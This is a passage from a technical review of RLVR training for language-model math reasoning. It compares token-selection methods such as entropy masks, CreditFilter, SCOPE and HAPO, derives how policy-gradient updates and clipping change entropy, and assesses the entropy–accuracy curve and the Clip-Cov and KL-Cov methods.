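Three other research groups tested the mask on Qwen2.5 models or their descendants. He and colleagues used it as a baseline for their method. In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ported the token-filtering code into a GRPO setup with a fixed random seed. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) trained on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table shows the mask's effect on each study's average score, in percentage points. Each study used its own set of benchmarks, so only large differences or changes of sign are meaningful.

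| Study | Starting model | Compared with | Effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DAPO | +0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, released code | Qwen3-8B | DAPO | +3.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, their own DAPO settings | Qwen3-8B | DAPO | −5.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 0.0 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | +0.7 |
| He and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B | DAPO | −1.4 |
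| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | −0.5 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | −0.7 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | +0.8 |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | +3.1 |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | +3.5 |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | +1.4 |

The mask usually preserves most of the benefit of training, but it doesn't reliably improve on training on all tokens. The two runs by Zhao and colleagues differ by more than nine points although they use the same model, problems and selection rule. The released code selects tokens in batches of 32 answers using the current policy's entropy, and also uses a warm-up, stronger weight decay and a more lenient grader. Such details can evidently matter more than the mask. In the runs by Lv and colleagues, the mask hardly changed accuracy and made answers slightly shorter, which fits the idea that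 longer answers contribute to the gain elsewhere. None of these reruns used the 14B or 32B models, so the largest gains remain untested.

### Ranking tokens within each answer

Zhao and colleagues traced some of the mask's problems to ranking tokens across the whole batch, which favors tokens from the more uncertain wrong answers. A confident correct answer can lose all of its tokens, so the mask also changes how much the model learns from wrong answers relative to correct ones. When they instead kept the top 20% of tokens within each answer, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on MATH-500, 12.9 on AIME 2024 and 11.4 on AIME 2025. These were single runs, but the gains were large on all three benchmarks.

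Their own method, CreditFilter, replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. If a token's entropy rank within its answer is $q$, from near 0 for the most uncertain token to 1 for the least, its advantage gets the weight

$$w(q) = \max\left(2^{-q/\lambda},\; \varepsilon\right)$$

For correct answers, $\lambda$ is 0.10 and the minimum weight $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The weight starts close to 1, falls to 0.5 at the 10% mark and 0.25 at the 20% mark, and levels off at 0.1 for the lower two thirds of the tokens. For wrong answers, $\lambda$ is 0.14 and there is no minimum. The values of $\lambda$ follow the decline in fork probability that Zhao and colleagues had measured in the base model. CreditFilter also shrinks the update from correct answers on problems the model already solves often, and it returns to equal weights when policy entropy gets very high.

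Over three seeds, CreditFilter beat DAPO by 7.7 points on MATH-500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. It also beat the 20% mask, trained with that method's released code, by 4 to 5 points, but that comparison used only one seed. The model trained with CreditFilter produced longer answers, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as the DAPO model in the same number of steps. CreditFilter still led after equal numbers of tokens.

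A control version of CreditFilter ranked each answer's tokens at random instead of by entropy, with everything else unchanged. It scored 1 to 4 points higher than DAPO and 3 to 8 points lower than CreditFilter, so most of the gain depended on giving high-entropy tokens the larger weights. The exact shape of the weights mattered less. A sharp cutoff at 20% within each answer, combined with the rest of the method, was about as accurate as CreditFilter over three seeds.

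In a shorter experiment, Zhao and colleagues took three checkpoints from the CreditFilter run and trained each for five more steps with either the entropy weights or equal ones. The entropy weights changed the model's predictions 1.4 to 2.3 times as much as equal weights did, measured by KL divergence, without changing its parameters more. But at a checkpoint from a DAPO run, they changed the predictions slightly less than equal weights did. So the effect of an update depends on the state of the model as well as on which tokens the update favors.

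### Surprise relative to entropy

An entropy mask looks only at how uncertain the model was, not at which token it then drew. Lv and colleagues combine the two in the relative surprisal index:

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{H_t}$$

The index is zero when the token is exactly as surprising as the average under the model's predictions. It is positive for likelier tokens, up to a maximum of 1, and negative for less likely ones. Lv and colleagues train only on tokens whose index is between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95, which depends on model size. This removes highly predictable tokens as well as very surprising ones.

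At an entropy of 1 nat, an upper limit of 0.8 keeps tokens with probabilities between about 0.001 and 0.82. At 0.1 nats, it keeps those between 0.50 and 0.98. The rule can therefore keep a fairly confident choice that a high-entropy mask would drop, but it excludes rare tokens at low-entropy positions. In the earlier example, where the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.03 at 0.23 nats, the index is about −14, so the model would not learn from the change of course.

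This rule improved on GRPO by 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.3 for the 3B model and 2.2 for the 7B model, and it made answers shorter. The gain depends considerably on the upper limit. For the 7B model, a limit of 0.8 gave the reported 2.2 points, but 0.9 gave only 0.1 and 0.95 gave 1.1. The reported result for each size is the best of three limits, chosen on the same benchmarks with one seed, so the gains are probably overstated.

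Both limits seem to matter. For the 3B model, the gain fell to 0.6 points without the upper limit and disappeared without the lower one. Fixed probability limits did worse than no selection. Training only on tokens with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 2.4 points, and narrower ranges were no better.

### Attention entropy

Li and colleagues select tokens by a different kind of entropy, that of the model's attention weights. When a language model predicts a token, its attention mechanism distributes weights over the earlier positions. The researchers average these weights over all the heads in one layer, calculate the entropy, and divide it by its maximum so that long contexts don't automatically score higher. The result is low when the prediction drew on a few earlier positions and high when it drew on many. It correlated only weakly with the entropy of the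 next-token prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty (−0.19 over 97,995 tokens).

Anchors are the 20% of each answer's tokens with the lowest attention entropy, and explorers are the 20% with the highest. Training on anchors alone was stable and finished 2.7 points below full DAPO on average. Training on explorers alone collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three beat full DAPO by 6.5 points on AIME, but the average over all eight runs was 12.3 points below full DAPO.

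The anchors don't fit a simple division between important and unimportant tokens. A model can get most of the benefit of training on all the tokens from a fifth of them, chosen at random rather than by next-token entropy. Training on the random fifth still worked better than training on the anchors, and its gradients were closer to those of full training.

Li and colleagues also kept every token and changed only the tokens' weights. Shifting the emphasis from low to high attention entropy during training beat full DAPO by an average of 2.8 points, and shifting it from high to low beat it by 2.5. The first schedule was much better on AIME and the second on the other benchmarks as a group. Since opposite schedules gave similar average gains, the improvement can't simply come from finding the right tokens.

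### Holding back a few tokens

Jang and colleagues let the model learn from every token but penalize changes at about 5% of them. Their method, SCOPE, calculates a score for each sampled token from its probability $p$ and the answer's advantage $A$:

$$s = p\,(1-p)\,\max(A, 0)$$

SCOPE gives each token a score, which is zero in answers whose reward was below their group's average. In better answers, the score is highest for tokens with a probability of 0.5 and close to zero for tokens that were almost certain or very unlikely. SCOPE adds a KL penalty at the highest-scoring 5% of tokens, to stop the model from becoming overconfident in tokens that it samples often enough for training to reinforce them repeatedly.

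For Qwen2.5-7B, SCOPE improved on GRPO by an average of 6.0 points over five benchmarks. Penalizing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered the average by 0.9 points. Choosing them at random from the top 20% by entropy raised it by 0.7, choosing them from high-entropy tokens with a positive advantage raised it by 3.1, and choosing them only from outside the top 20% lowered it by 2.5. Jang and colleagues found that SCOPE improved on GRPO with all ten seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They settled on 5% after trying shares from 0% to 100% on the same benchmarks, which may favor that setting.

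Adding SCOPE to the 20% mask raised the 7B model's average by another 3.1 points. The two methods seem to conflict, because SCOPE limits change at the kind of token the mask makes the model learn from. But learning from uncertain choices may help most when the model doesn't become certain about them too quickly.

### Small changes in weight

Removing tokens completely may also be unnecessary. He and colleagues' own method, HAPO, slightly strengthens the advantage of tokens with above-average entropy and weakens that of the others:

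$$A'_{i,t} = A_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}(A_i)\,C_{i,t}$$

Here $C_{i,t}$ is the number of standard deviations by which the token's entropy exceeds the average for the prompt's answers, capped in either direction at half the size of the advantage. Since $\alpha$ is 0.2, each token's advantage changes by at most 10%.

Even so, HAPO scored 1.4 points higher than DAPO and 0.7 higher than the 20% mask for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, it beat DAPO by 1.9 points and the mask by 3.3. In an ablation with three trials per setting, He and colleagues restored the ordinary weight of one of the four token groups at a time. The average fell by 1.2 to 1.4 points for the high-entropy groups and by 0.5 to 0.9 points for the low-entropy ones, so adjusting low-entropy tokens also helped, but less.

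The researchers who devised cross-sampling tried a similar adjustment based on how much each token's probability had just changed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and gave each token the weight

$$w_t = 1 + s\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\text{KL}_t}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\text{KL}_t$ estimates the divergence between the current policy and the one that wrote the answer, and $s$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A token that has not changed has a weight of exactly 1. With a positive $\alpha$, tokens that have changed get a larger weight, and with a negative $\alpha$, a smaller one.

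Accuracy rose both when the tokens that changed most got more weight and when they got less. Over three runs each, average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC was 45.05% with more weight and 44.92% with less, compared with 42.48% for ordinary DAPO. The baseline varied by 1.35 points between runs, so some of the gain could be chance, but there is no sign that one direction is better than the other. If training benefits from concentrating on these tokens, giving them less weight should have lowered accuracy.

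### Selected tokens and changed tokens

Lv and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much reinforcement learning had changed the model at each position. The tokens within their selection rule's limits included more of the high-divergence positions than a high-entropy selection did. However, a rule that selects more tokens will usually include more of the changed ones, so this doesn't show that their rule is more precise.

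Training on only some tokens can also change the model's predictions at the others. The model uses the same weights at every position, so an update at "however" can alter the probability of a digit or an equals sign elsewhere. A different choice at an uncertain position also leads to different text, including predictable tokens that the mask excludes from training. Selective training can therefore show which tokens provide enough signal for learning, but finding where the model changed still requires comparing the base and trained models token by token.

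## Why policy entropy falls, in theory

Ordinary GRPO often drives policy entropy toward zero, and some of the selective-training runs did so faster. To explain this, researchers calculate how one update changes the entropy at a single position. They first relate entropy to the logits using only calculus, then relate the logits to the rewards, which requires much stronger assumptions.

### From logits to entropy

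Take one position with logits $z_k$, probabilities $p_k$ at a temperature of 1, and entropy $H$. Raising one logit raises that token's probability and lowers all the others in proportion:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = p_j\,(\mathbb{I}[j=k] - p_k)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}[j=k]$ is 1 when $j$ and $k$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the entropy then gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

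The 1 in the bracket drops out because the probabilities always add up to 1. If an update changes every logit by a small amount $\delta z_k$, the effects add up:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_k p_k\,(\log p_k + H)\,\delta z_k = -\text{Cov}_{k \sim p}\left(\log p_k,\; \delta z_k\right)$$

The last step works because the average of $\log p_k$ is $-H$, so the bracket is the deviation of each token's log-probability from the average. Entropy therefore falls when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues give this covariance form as a lemma, and *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds its analysis on the change of a single logit.

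Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.802 nats. For the first token, $\log p + H$ is −0.357 + 0.802 = 0.445. Raising its logit by 0.1 changes the entropy by about −0.7 × 0.445 × 0.1 = −0.031 nats. For the third token, $\log p + H$ is −2.303 + 0.802 = −1.501, and the same increase raises the entropy by about 0.015 nats. Recomputing the softmax gives a fall of 0.032 and a rise of 0.015, so the approximation is good for changes of this size.

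The effect changes sign at a probability of $e^{-H}$ (one divided by the effective number of choices), which is 0.45 here. Raising a token's logit concentrates the distribution if the token's probability is above this level and spreads it out if the probability is below.

### From rewards to logits

To predict the logit changes, Cui and colleagues assume that every logit at every position is a separate number that training can adjust on its own. Let $A_k$ be the advantage of choosing token $k$, measured against the average at that position. The policy gradient method moves the logits in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. With a step size $\eta$, it changes logit $k$ by $\eta\, p_k A_k$, so

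$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{k \sim p}\left(\log p_k,\; p_k A_k\right)$$

The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, not by how much it changes the parameters. This removes the factor $p_k$ from the logit change:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{k \sim p}\left(\log p_k,\; A_k\right)$$

The natural policy gradient is too slow for most language-model training, but Cui and colleagues apply its formula to PPO-like algorithms because these also limit how far an update moves the policy.

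In the three-token example, suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time after the first token, 40% after the second and 20% after the third. Its overall success rate is 52%, so the advantages are 0.08, −0.12 and −0.32. With $\eta = 1$, entropy falls by 0.026 nats under the policy gradient and 0.092 under the natural policy gradient. If the success rates were instead 20%, 40% and 60%, the advantages would have the same sizes but opposite signs, and entropy would rise by the same amounts.

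Entropy therefore falls if the tokens to which the model gives higher probability also tend to lead to success more often. Base models seem to meet this condition. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones before RLVR. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance was large at first, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive throughout. It was smaller for hard problems, where the model's probabilities are a poorer guide to success.

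### The effect of one sampled token

GRPO doesn't know the average advantage of each possible token. It samples one token and applies the advantage of the whole answer to it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, calculate the effect of such an update. If the model sampled token $a$ and the answer's advantage is $A$, the logit of $a$ changes by $\eta A (1-p_a)$ and every other logit by $-\eta A\,p_v$. Substituting these changes into the entropy formula gives

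$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\left[p_a(\log p_a + H) - \sum_v p_v^2\,(\log p_v + H)\right]$$

Everything to the right of $\eta$, including the minus sign, is the entropy polarity of the update. The table shows the resulting entropy change in nats for the three-token example with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Probability of the sampled token | Correct answer, $A = 1$ | Wrong answer, $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.014 | +0.014 |
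| 0.2 | +0.033 | −0.033 |
| 0.1 | +0.032 | −0.032 |

Reinforcing a likely token or suppressing an unlikely one lowers entropy, and doing the opposite to either token raises it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* treats these updates as two opposing flows. In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the entropy-lowering flow was much stronger for the first 50 steps, while policy entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero. After that, the net flow was close to zero.

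Frequency alone isn't enough to explain the imbalance, although several of these papers argue that updates reinforcing likely tokens dominate because the model samples those tokens more often. In the middle column of the table, the likely token lowers entropy by 0.014 nats in 70% of draws, an average contribution of −0.010. The other two tokens are rarer but have larger effects, and together they contribute +0.010. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that these contributions cancel exactly for any distribution if the advantage is independent of which token the model sampled, so the expected first-order change in entropy is zero. A fall therefore requires either a link between probability and success or something that the first-order formula leaves out.

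Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derived a different estimate for their training method, STEER. It depends on four factors: whether clipping removes the update, the advantage, the token's probability and the entropy at the position. Probability and entropy enter through the expression

$$-p_a(1-p_a)(\log p_a + H)$$

This is the effect of changing the sampled token's own logit, ignoring the changes to the other logits that accompany it. In the three-token example, this effect changes sign at a probability of 0.45, whereas the full formula changes sign at about 0.60. The two can therefore have opposite signs for moderately likely tokens, but they have the same sign for very likely and very unlikely ones.

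STEER gives less weight to tokens with a large estimated change in entropy. A popular alternative gives high-entropy tokens larger advantages to encourage exploration, but the analysis suggests this can lower entropy instead, because entropy can rise or fall most at those positions. Hao and colleagues tested two such methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With both, once entropy began to decline, it fell faster than under GRPO.

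### Correct answers and wrong answers

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with an entropy of 0.37 nats, and took four gradient steps on each batch. By the end of training, entropy had fallen to 0.018 nats with ordinary GRPO and to 0.015 without the negative-advantage tokens, but it had risen to 0.88 without the positive-advantage tokens. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern.

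The first-order formula does not predict this contrast. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so rewarding correct answers with 1 and penalizing wrong answers with −1 move the policy in the same direction on average. Under the formula, a model with roughly correct preferences should lose entropy either way.

The size of the steps may explain part of the difference. Reinforcing a rare token raises entropy at first, but once that token becomes the likely one, further reinforcement lowers it. With an exaggerated step of $\eta = 2$ in the three-token example, reinforcing the sampled token lowers entropy by 0.23 nats on average, while suppressing it lowers entropy by only 0.01. Repeated updates on the same batch could have a similar effect. Step size still doesn't explain the large rise in entropy when Jin and colleagues trained without positive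 advantages, so their experiment is better evidence than the theory for the role of correct answers.

### Why a few tokens matter so much

At most positions the model is nearly certain of the next token, so the change in entropy given by the formula is almost zero. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and another has the rest, raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.031 nats in the three-token example.

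Cui and colleagues measured the concentration in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. For each token in a batch, they subtracted the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplied the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products.

| Tokens, ranked by product | Average product |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
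| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

The top half of the tokens adds 0.076 to the overall average and the bottom half subtracts 0.073, so the covariance is a small difference between two large totals. The top 0.2% alone contributes 0.006, twice the net figure, so removing those tokens would make the covariance negative. This is why Cui and colleagues' methods for preserving entropy, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, need to restrain only a tiny share of tokens. Luo and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that, for long answers and large batches, slightly more weight on the rare tokens of correct answers is enough to turn a fall in entropy into a rise.

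The extreme tokens probably come mainly from wrong answers. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so for a token in a correct answer the first factor cannot exceed the average surprise, which is roughly the policy entropy. With eight answers per prompt, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments, the advantage is at most about 2.6, so even at a policy entropy of 1 nat the product for such a token could hardly exceed 2.6. The product for an unlikely token in a wrong answer has no such limit, because the token's log-probability can be very low.

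Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found a matching pattern in trained Qwen2.5 models. In failed answers, the tokens above the 99th percentile accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance, compared with 2% to 18% in successful ones. They set the cutoffs separately for the two groups, so these shares show how concentrated the covariance is within each group, not which group contributes more in total. Failed answers can contain a few large updates that lower entropy and many small ones that raise it, which would reconcile this result with the training runs by Jin and colleagues.

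### The two clipping limits

Clipping also biases entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, split the first-order change in entropy into the effect of the rewards without clipping, the effect of the lower clipping limit and the effect of the upper limit. They show that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

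The upper limit mostly stops unlikely tokens in correct answers from rising further. Those updates would have raised entropy, so blocking them lowers it. The lower limit mostly stops unlikely tokens in wrong answers from falling further, which would have lowered entropy. Likely tokens rarely reach the upper limit, for the reason given in the discussion of clip-higher, and they rarely reach the lower one either. If the lower limit is a 20% drop, a token with probability 0.95 would have to fall to 0.76 to reach it, which takes a change of about 1.8 in its logit relative to the others. A token with probability 0.01 reaches its lower limit after a change of 0.23.

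The argument holds only if most positions have one dominant token. Park and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. The top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they trained a model with freshly initialized weights, whose predictions were close to uniform, clipping had no such bias and entropy stayed roughly constant.

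Random rewards separate the effect of clipping from the effect of learning, because the advantages carry no information about the answers. With both clipping limits at 0.2, policy entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the upper limit had a stronger effect than the lower one. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model learned anything from the rewards.

The theory behind this result assumes simple gradient steps, but developers usually train with the AdamW optimizer. Park and colleagues therefore ran a test with AdamW and real rewards. They copied a Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimizer state after one update, then applied the next update four ways, with no limits, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both. On the same text, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006 nats.

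Longer runs by Jin and colleagues agree. The first row of the table is the ordinary GRPO run described above.

| Upper limit | Lower limit | Final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.539 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.047 |
| None | None | 0.067 |

Clipping can't be the whole cause, since entropy fell in the last run as well. It also fell to 0.12 nats when Jin and colleagues took only one step per batch, which leaves nothing to clip. Park and colleagues removed only the upper clipping limit and saw entropy rise with random rewards but fall with real ones. Real rewards therefore lower entropy by themselves, as the covariance formula predicts for a model whose most likely answers are mostly right.

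### Tests that disagree

Yu and colleagues tested the formula on 11 training runs with two sizes of Qwen2.5 model and six training methods. Across 44 transitions between successive checkpoints, the formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42, or 95.5%. The predicted sizes of the changes were also close, with a correlation of 0.97 and a median error of 12.7%. This is stronger evidence than the match in direction, because entropy usually falls in such runs and always guessing a decrease might also get many directions right.

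Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance, in both its policy gradient and natural policy gradient forms, during five training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The covariance's rank correlation with the measured fall in entropy was generally weak. They suggest the optimizer is responsible. The theory assumes plain gradient steps, but AdamW rescales the updates, so the logits need not change in proportion to the advantages.

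Both results can hold because the tests cover different parts of the theory. Yu and colleagues put the actual logit changes into the formula, which tests only the calculus that connects logits to entropy. Jin and colleagues predicted the entropy change from the advantages, so their test also depends on the assumed link between advantages and logits. Both the optimizer and the weights shared across positions can break this link. The tests also differ in time scale, since Yu and colleagues compared checkpoints far enough apart for the change in entropy to stand out from the noise, whereas Jin and colleagues compared consecutive steps.

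The optimizer is probably not the only reason for the weak correlations. In tests on three models, Hao and colleagues also found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 between the covariance estimate and the measured entropy change. Their own estimate is also based on advantages and a simplified gradient step, but its correlations were 0.61 to 0.72. They blame the covariance estimate's assumption that entropy is the same throughout a batch. The formula compares alternative tokens at one position, but a training batch usually contains only one sampled token per position, so a covariance calculated from the batch compares tokens in unrelated contexts.

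Cui and colleagues' own test avoids this problem by treating each complete answer as a single choice and comparing only answers to the same prompt. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B without clipping, the covariance and the fall in entropy showed only similar trends, although their abstract describes an exact match.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a related approximation using two other simplifications that may also matter. It assumes that the gradients for different tokens at a position are orthogonal, so that reinforcing one token doesn't affect another, and it treats the gradients' lengths as constant. Neither assumption holds in the three-token example if the logits are the parameters. The squared length of the gradient is 0.14 for the most likely token and 1.34 for the least likely.

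### Lost errors and lost alternatives

All these formulas describe the entropy at a fixed position in a fixed text, so they leave out any change in policy entropy that comes from the model writing different text.

The formulas also can't be used to tell a useful loss of entropy from a harmful one. In the three-token example, raising the first logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.031 nats whether the other two tokens begin errors or valid methods. Training can even favor one of two equally good methods. Suppose the first two tokens each lead to success 60% of the time and the third 20% of the time. The policy gradient raises the first logit by $0.028\,\eta$ and the second by only $0.008\,\eta$, because each change is proportional to the token's current probability. The natural policy gradient would raise both logits by the same amount, which would keep the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities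 unchanged.

Yu and colleagues therefore separate successful answers from failed ones, and different valid methods from rewordings of the same method. Separating answers by outcome helps only partly, because an unlikely token in a failed answer may be a good step that came before the mistake, and GRPO suppresses both.

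## What falling entropy predicts in training runs

Training software records policy entropy with almost no extra compute, so a reliable link between entropy and accuracy would let researchers estimate early in a run how much accuracy could still improve. Cui and colleagues found a close link in runs without entropy control.

### The entropy–performance curve

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), on mathematics or programming problems. They set both clipping limits to 0.2 and used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus (a term in the objective that rewards high entropy). On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the shares had reached 94% and 93%.

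For each model, the accuracy $R$ on test problems followed the policy entropy $\mathcal{H}$ closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each run. Since $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the effective number of choices, accuracy falls by $a$ for each additional choice. At zero entropy only one choice remains, so the accuracy ceiling is $b - a$. If $a$ were 20 percentage points and $b$ were 65%, the curve would give 38% accuracy at 0.3 nats and a ceiling of 45%.

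They then fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models, about 15% of the run, and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for programming. The error for final accuracy was 0.5 points for mathematics and 1.9 for programming.

This forecast is easier than it sounds. If these runs resembled the average one, the models had already made more than three quarters of their gain by then. The formula also has no time variable, so predicting accuracy at a later step requires the entropy at that step. It can give only the ceiling in advance, and that ceiling applies only if entropy falls to zero.

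A close fit also doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and any two quantities that do this in step will trace a nearly smooth curve when plotted against each other. The exponential form adds little at low entropy, because between zero and 0.37 nats, the starting entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the curve departs from a straight line by less than 5% of its total change.

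For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO and two other algorithms that estimate the advantage differently produced the same curve. Cui and colleagues concluded that $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data, not on the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so researchers could use small models to estimate a larger model's ceiling.

They doubt that the relationship is universal, because other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training answers that the model did not write itself. They attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. If they are right, preserving entropy should raise the ceiling.

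### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Standard ways of preserving entropy did not help. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 or less had little effect on entropy, while a coefficient of 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but performed no better than the other settings. A KL penalty toward a reference model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus does not help because it raises entropy everywhere, including at the many positions where the next token should be predictable.

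Cui and colleagues therefore restrained only the tokens that, according to the covariance formula, cause the fall in entropy. They identify these tokens by their covariance product, which is a token's log-probability times its advantage, both measured relative to the batch average. Clip-Cov randomly picks some of the tokens whose product lies between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update, which removes only 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov keeps every token but, on those with the largest products, adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the answer. It applies this penalty to 0.2% of tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02% for Qwen2.5-32B.

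After entropy had leveled off under GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov as under GRPO. The table gives the 32B models' differences from GRPO in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +13.8 | +10.5 | +15.0 |
| AIME 2025 | +6.1 | +6.5 | +14.6 |
| AMC | −0.2 | −2.5 | +4.8 |
| MATH-500 | −7.0 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| OMNI-MATH | −0.1 | +6.8 | +3.9 |
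| OlympiadBench | −1.1 | +13.6 | +5.4 |
| Minerva | −2.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Mean of the seven | +1.3 | +5.5 | +6.4 |

(The paper's own averages differ slightly from the means of its seven scores, and put Clip-Cov 4.5 points ahead of GRPO.)

Clip-higher improved scores only on the two AIME sets. It helped early in training, but then became unstable and lost accuracy. For the 7B model, the mean gains were smaller, at 0.8 points for clip-higher, 2.7 for Clip-Cov and 2.0 for KL-Cov. With one score per condition, differences of that size could be due to chance.

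In the 32B comparison, GRPO had used up nearly all its entropy, so its final accuracy should be close to the ceiling, $b - a$, for that model and data. KL-Cov scored higher with more entropy left, although on the fitted curve more entropy always means less accuracy. In the earlier example, this would be like reaching 50% at 0.3 nats, 12 points above the curve and 5 above the ceiling. The formula therefore describes training in which nothing controls entropy, and $b - a$ is the accuracy such training reaches when entropy runs out, not a limit of the model. The coefficients seemed independent of the algorithm because none of the algorithms compared was designed to preserve entropy.

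The extra entropy may not have caused the extra accuracy. Cui and colleagues could set entropy to different levels by restraining more tokens or strengthening the penalty, but they found no relationship between the entropy level and the model's performance. Both methods also change which tokens the model learns from, and this may matter more than the entropy.

### Improvement without a loss of entropy

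Jin and colleagues tested more directly whether entropy has to fall for a model to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that grew stronger whenever entropy was below its starting level and weaker whenever it was above. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 24.0 points, compared with 21.4 under ordinary GRPO, where entropy collapsed, so the model could improve this much without the collapse. Preserving entropy added little, though. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the two runs differed by only 0.4 points.

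*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Entropy can stay level or rise while training accuracy improves if the update leaves out answers with positive advantages. Entrocraft, the method built on this result, discards some sampled answers before each update so that entropy follows a preset schedule, like those used for the learning rate.

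Conversely, two runs can have the same entropy and very different accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares training with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy fell along almost the same curve in both runs, step for step. The model trained with larger batches performed much better throughout, having learned from 2.7 times as much data at any given step.

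### Why entropy rises in some runs and collapses in others

Wang and colleagues compared base and trained models and found that training raised entropy most at the positions where it was already high, and hardly changed it elsewhere. This seems to contradict the entropy collapse that Cui and colleagues describe.

The two groups averaged over different text. Wang and colleagues ran the base and trained models over the same answers, whereas policy entropy is measured on text the current policy writes. This difference could change the size of an effect, but it can't reconcile the two results. If a fifth of all positions have an entropy of 1 nat, the average is at least 0.2 nats, so a policy with an average near zero cannot have kept many uncertain positions. The way the positions were grouped doesn't explain the rise either. Positions picked for high entropy in one model tend to have somewhat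 lower entropy in another, because some were picked by chance, and this would have produced a fall.

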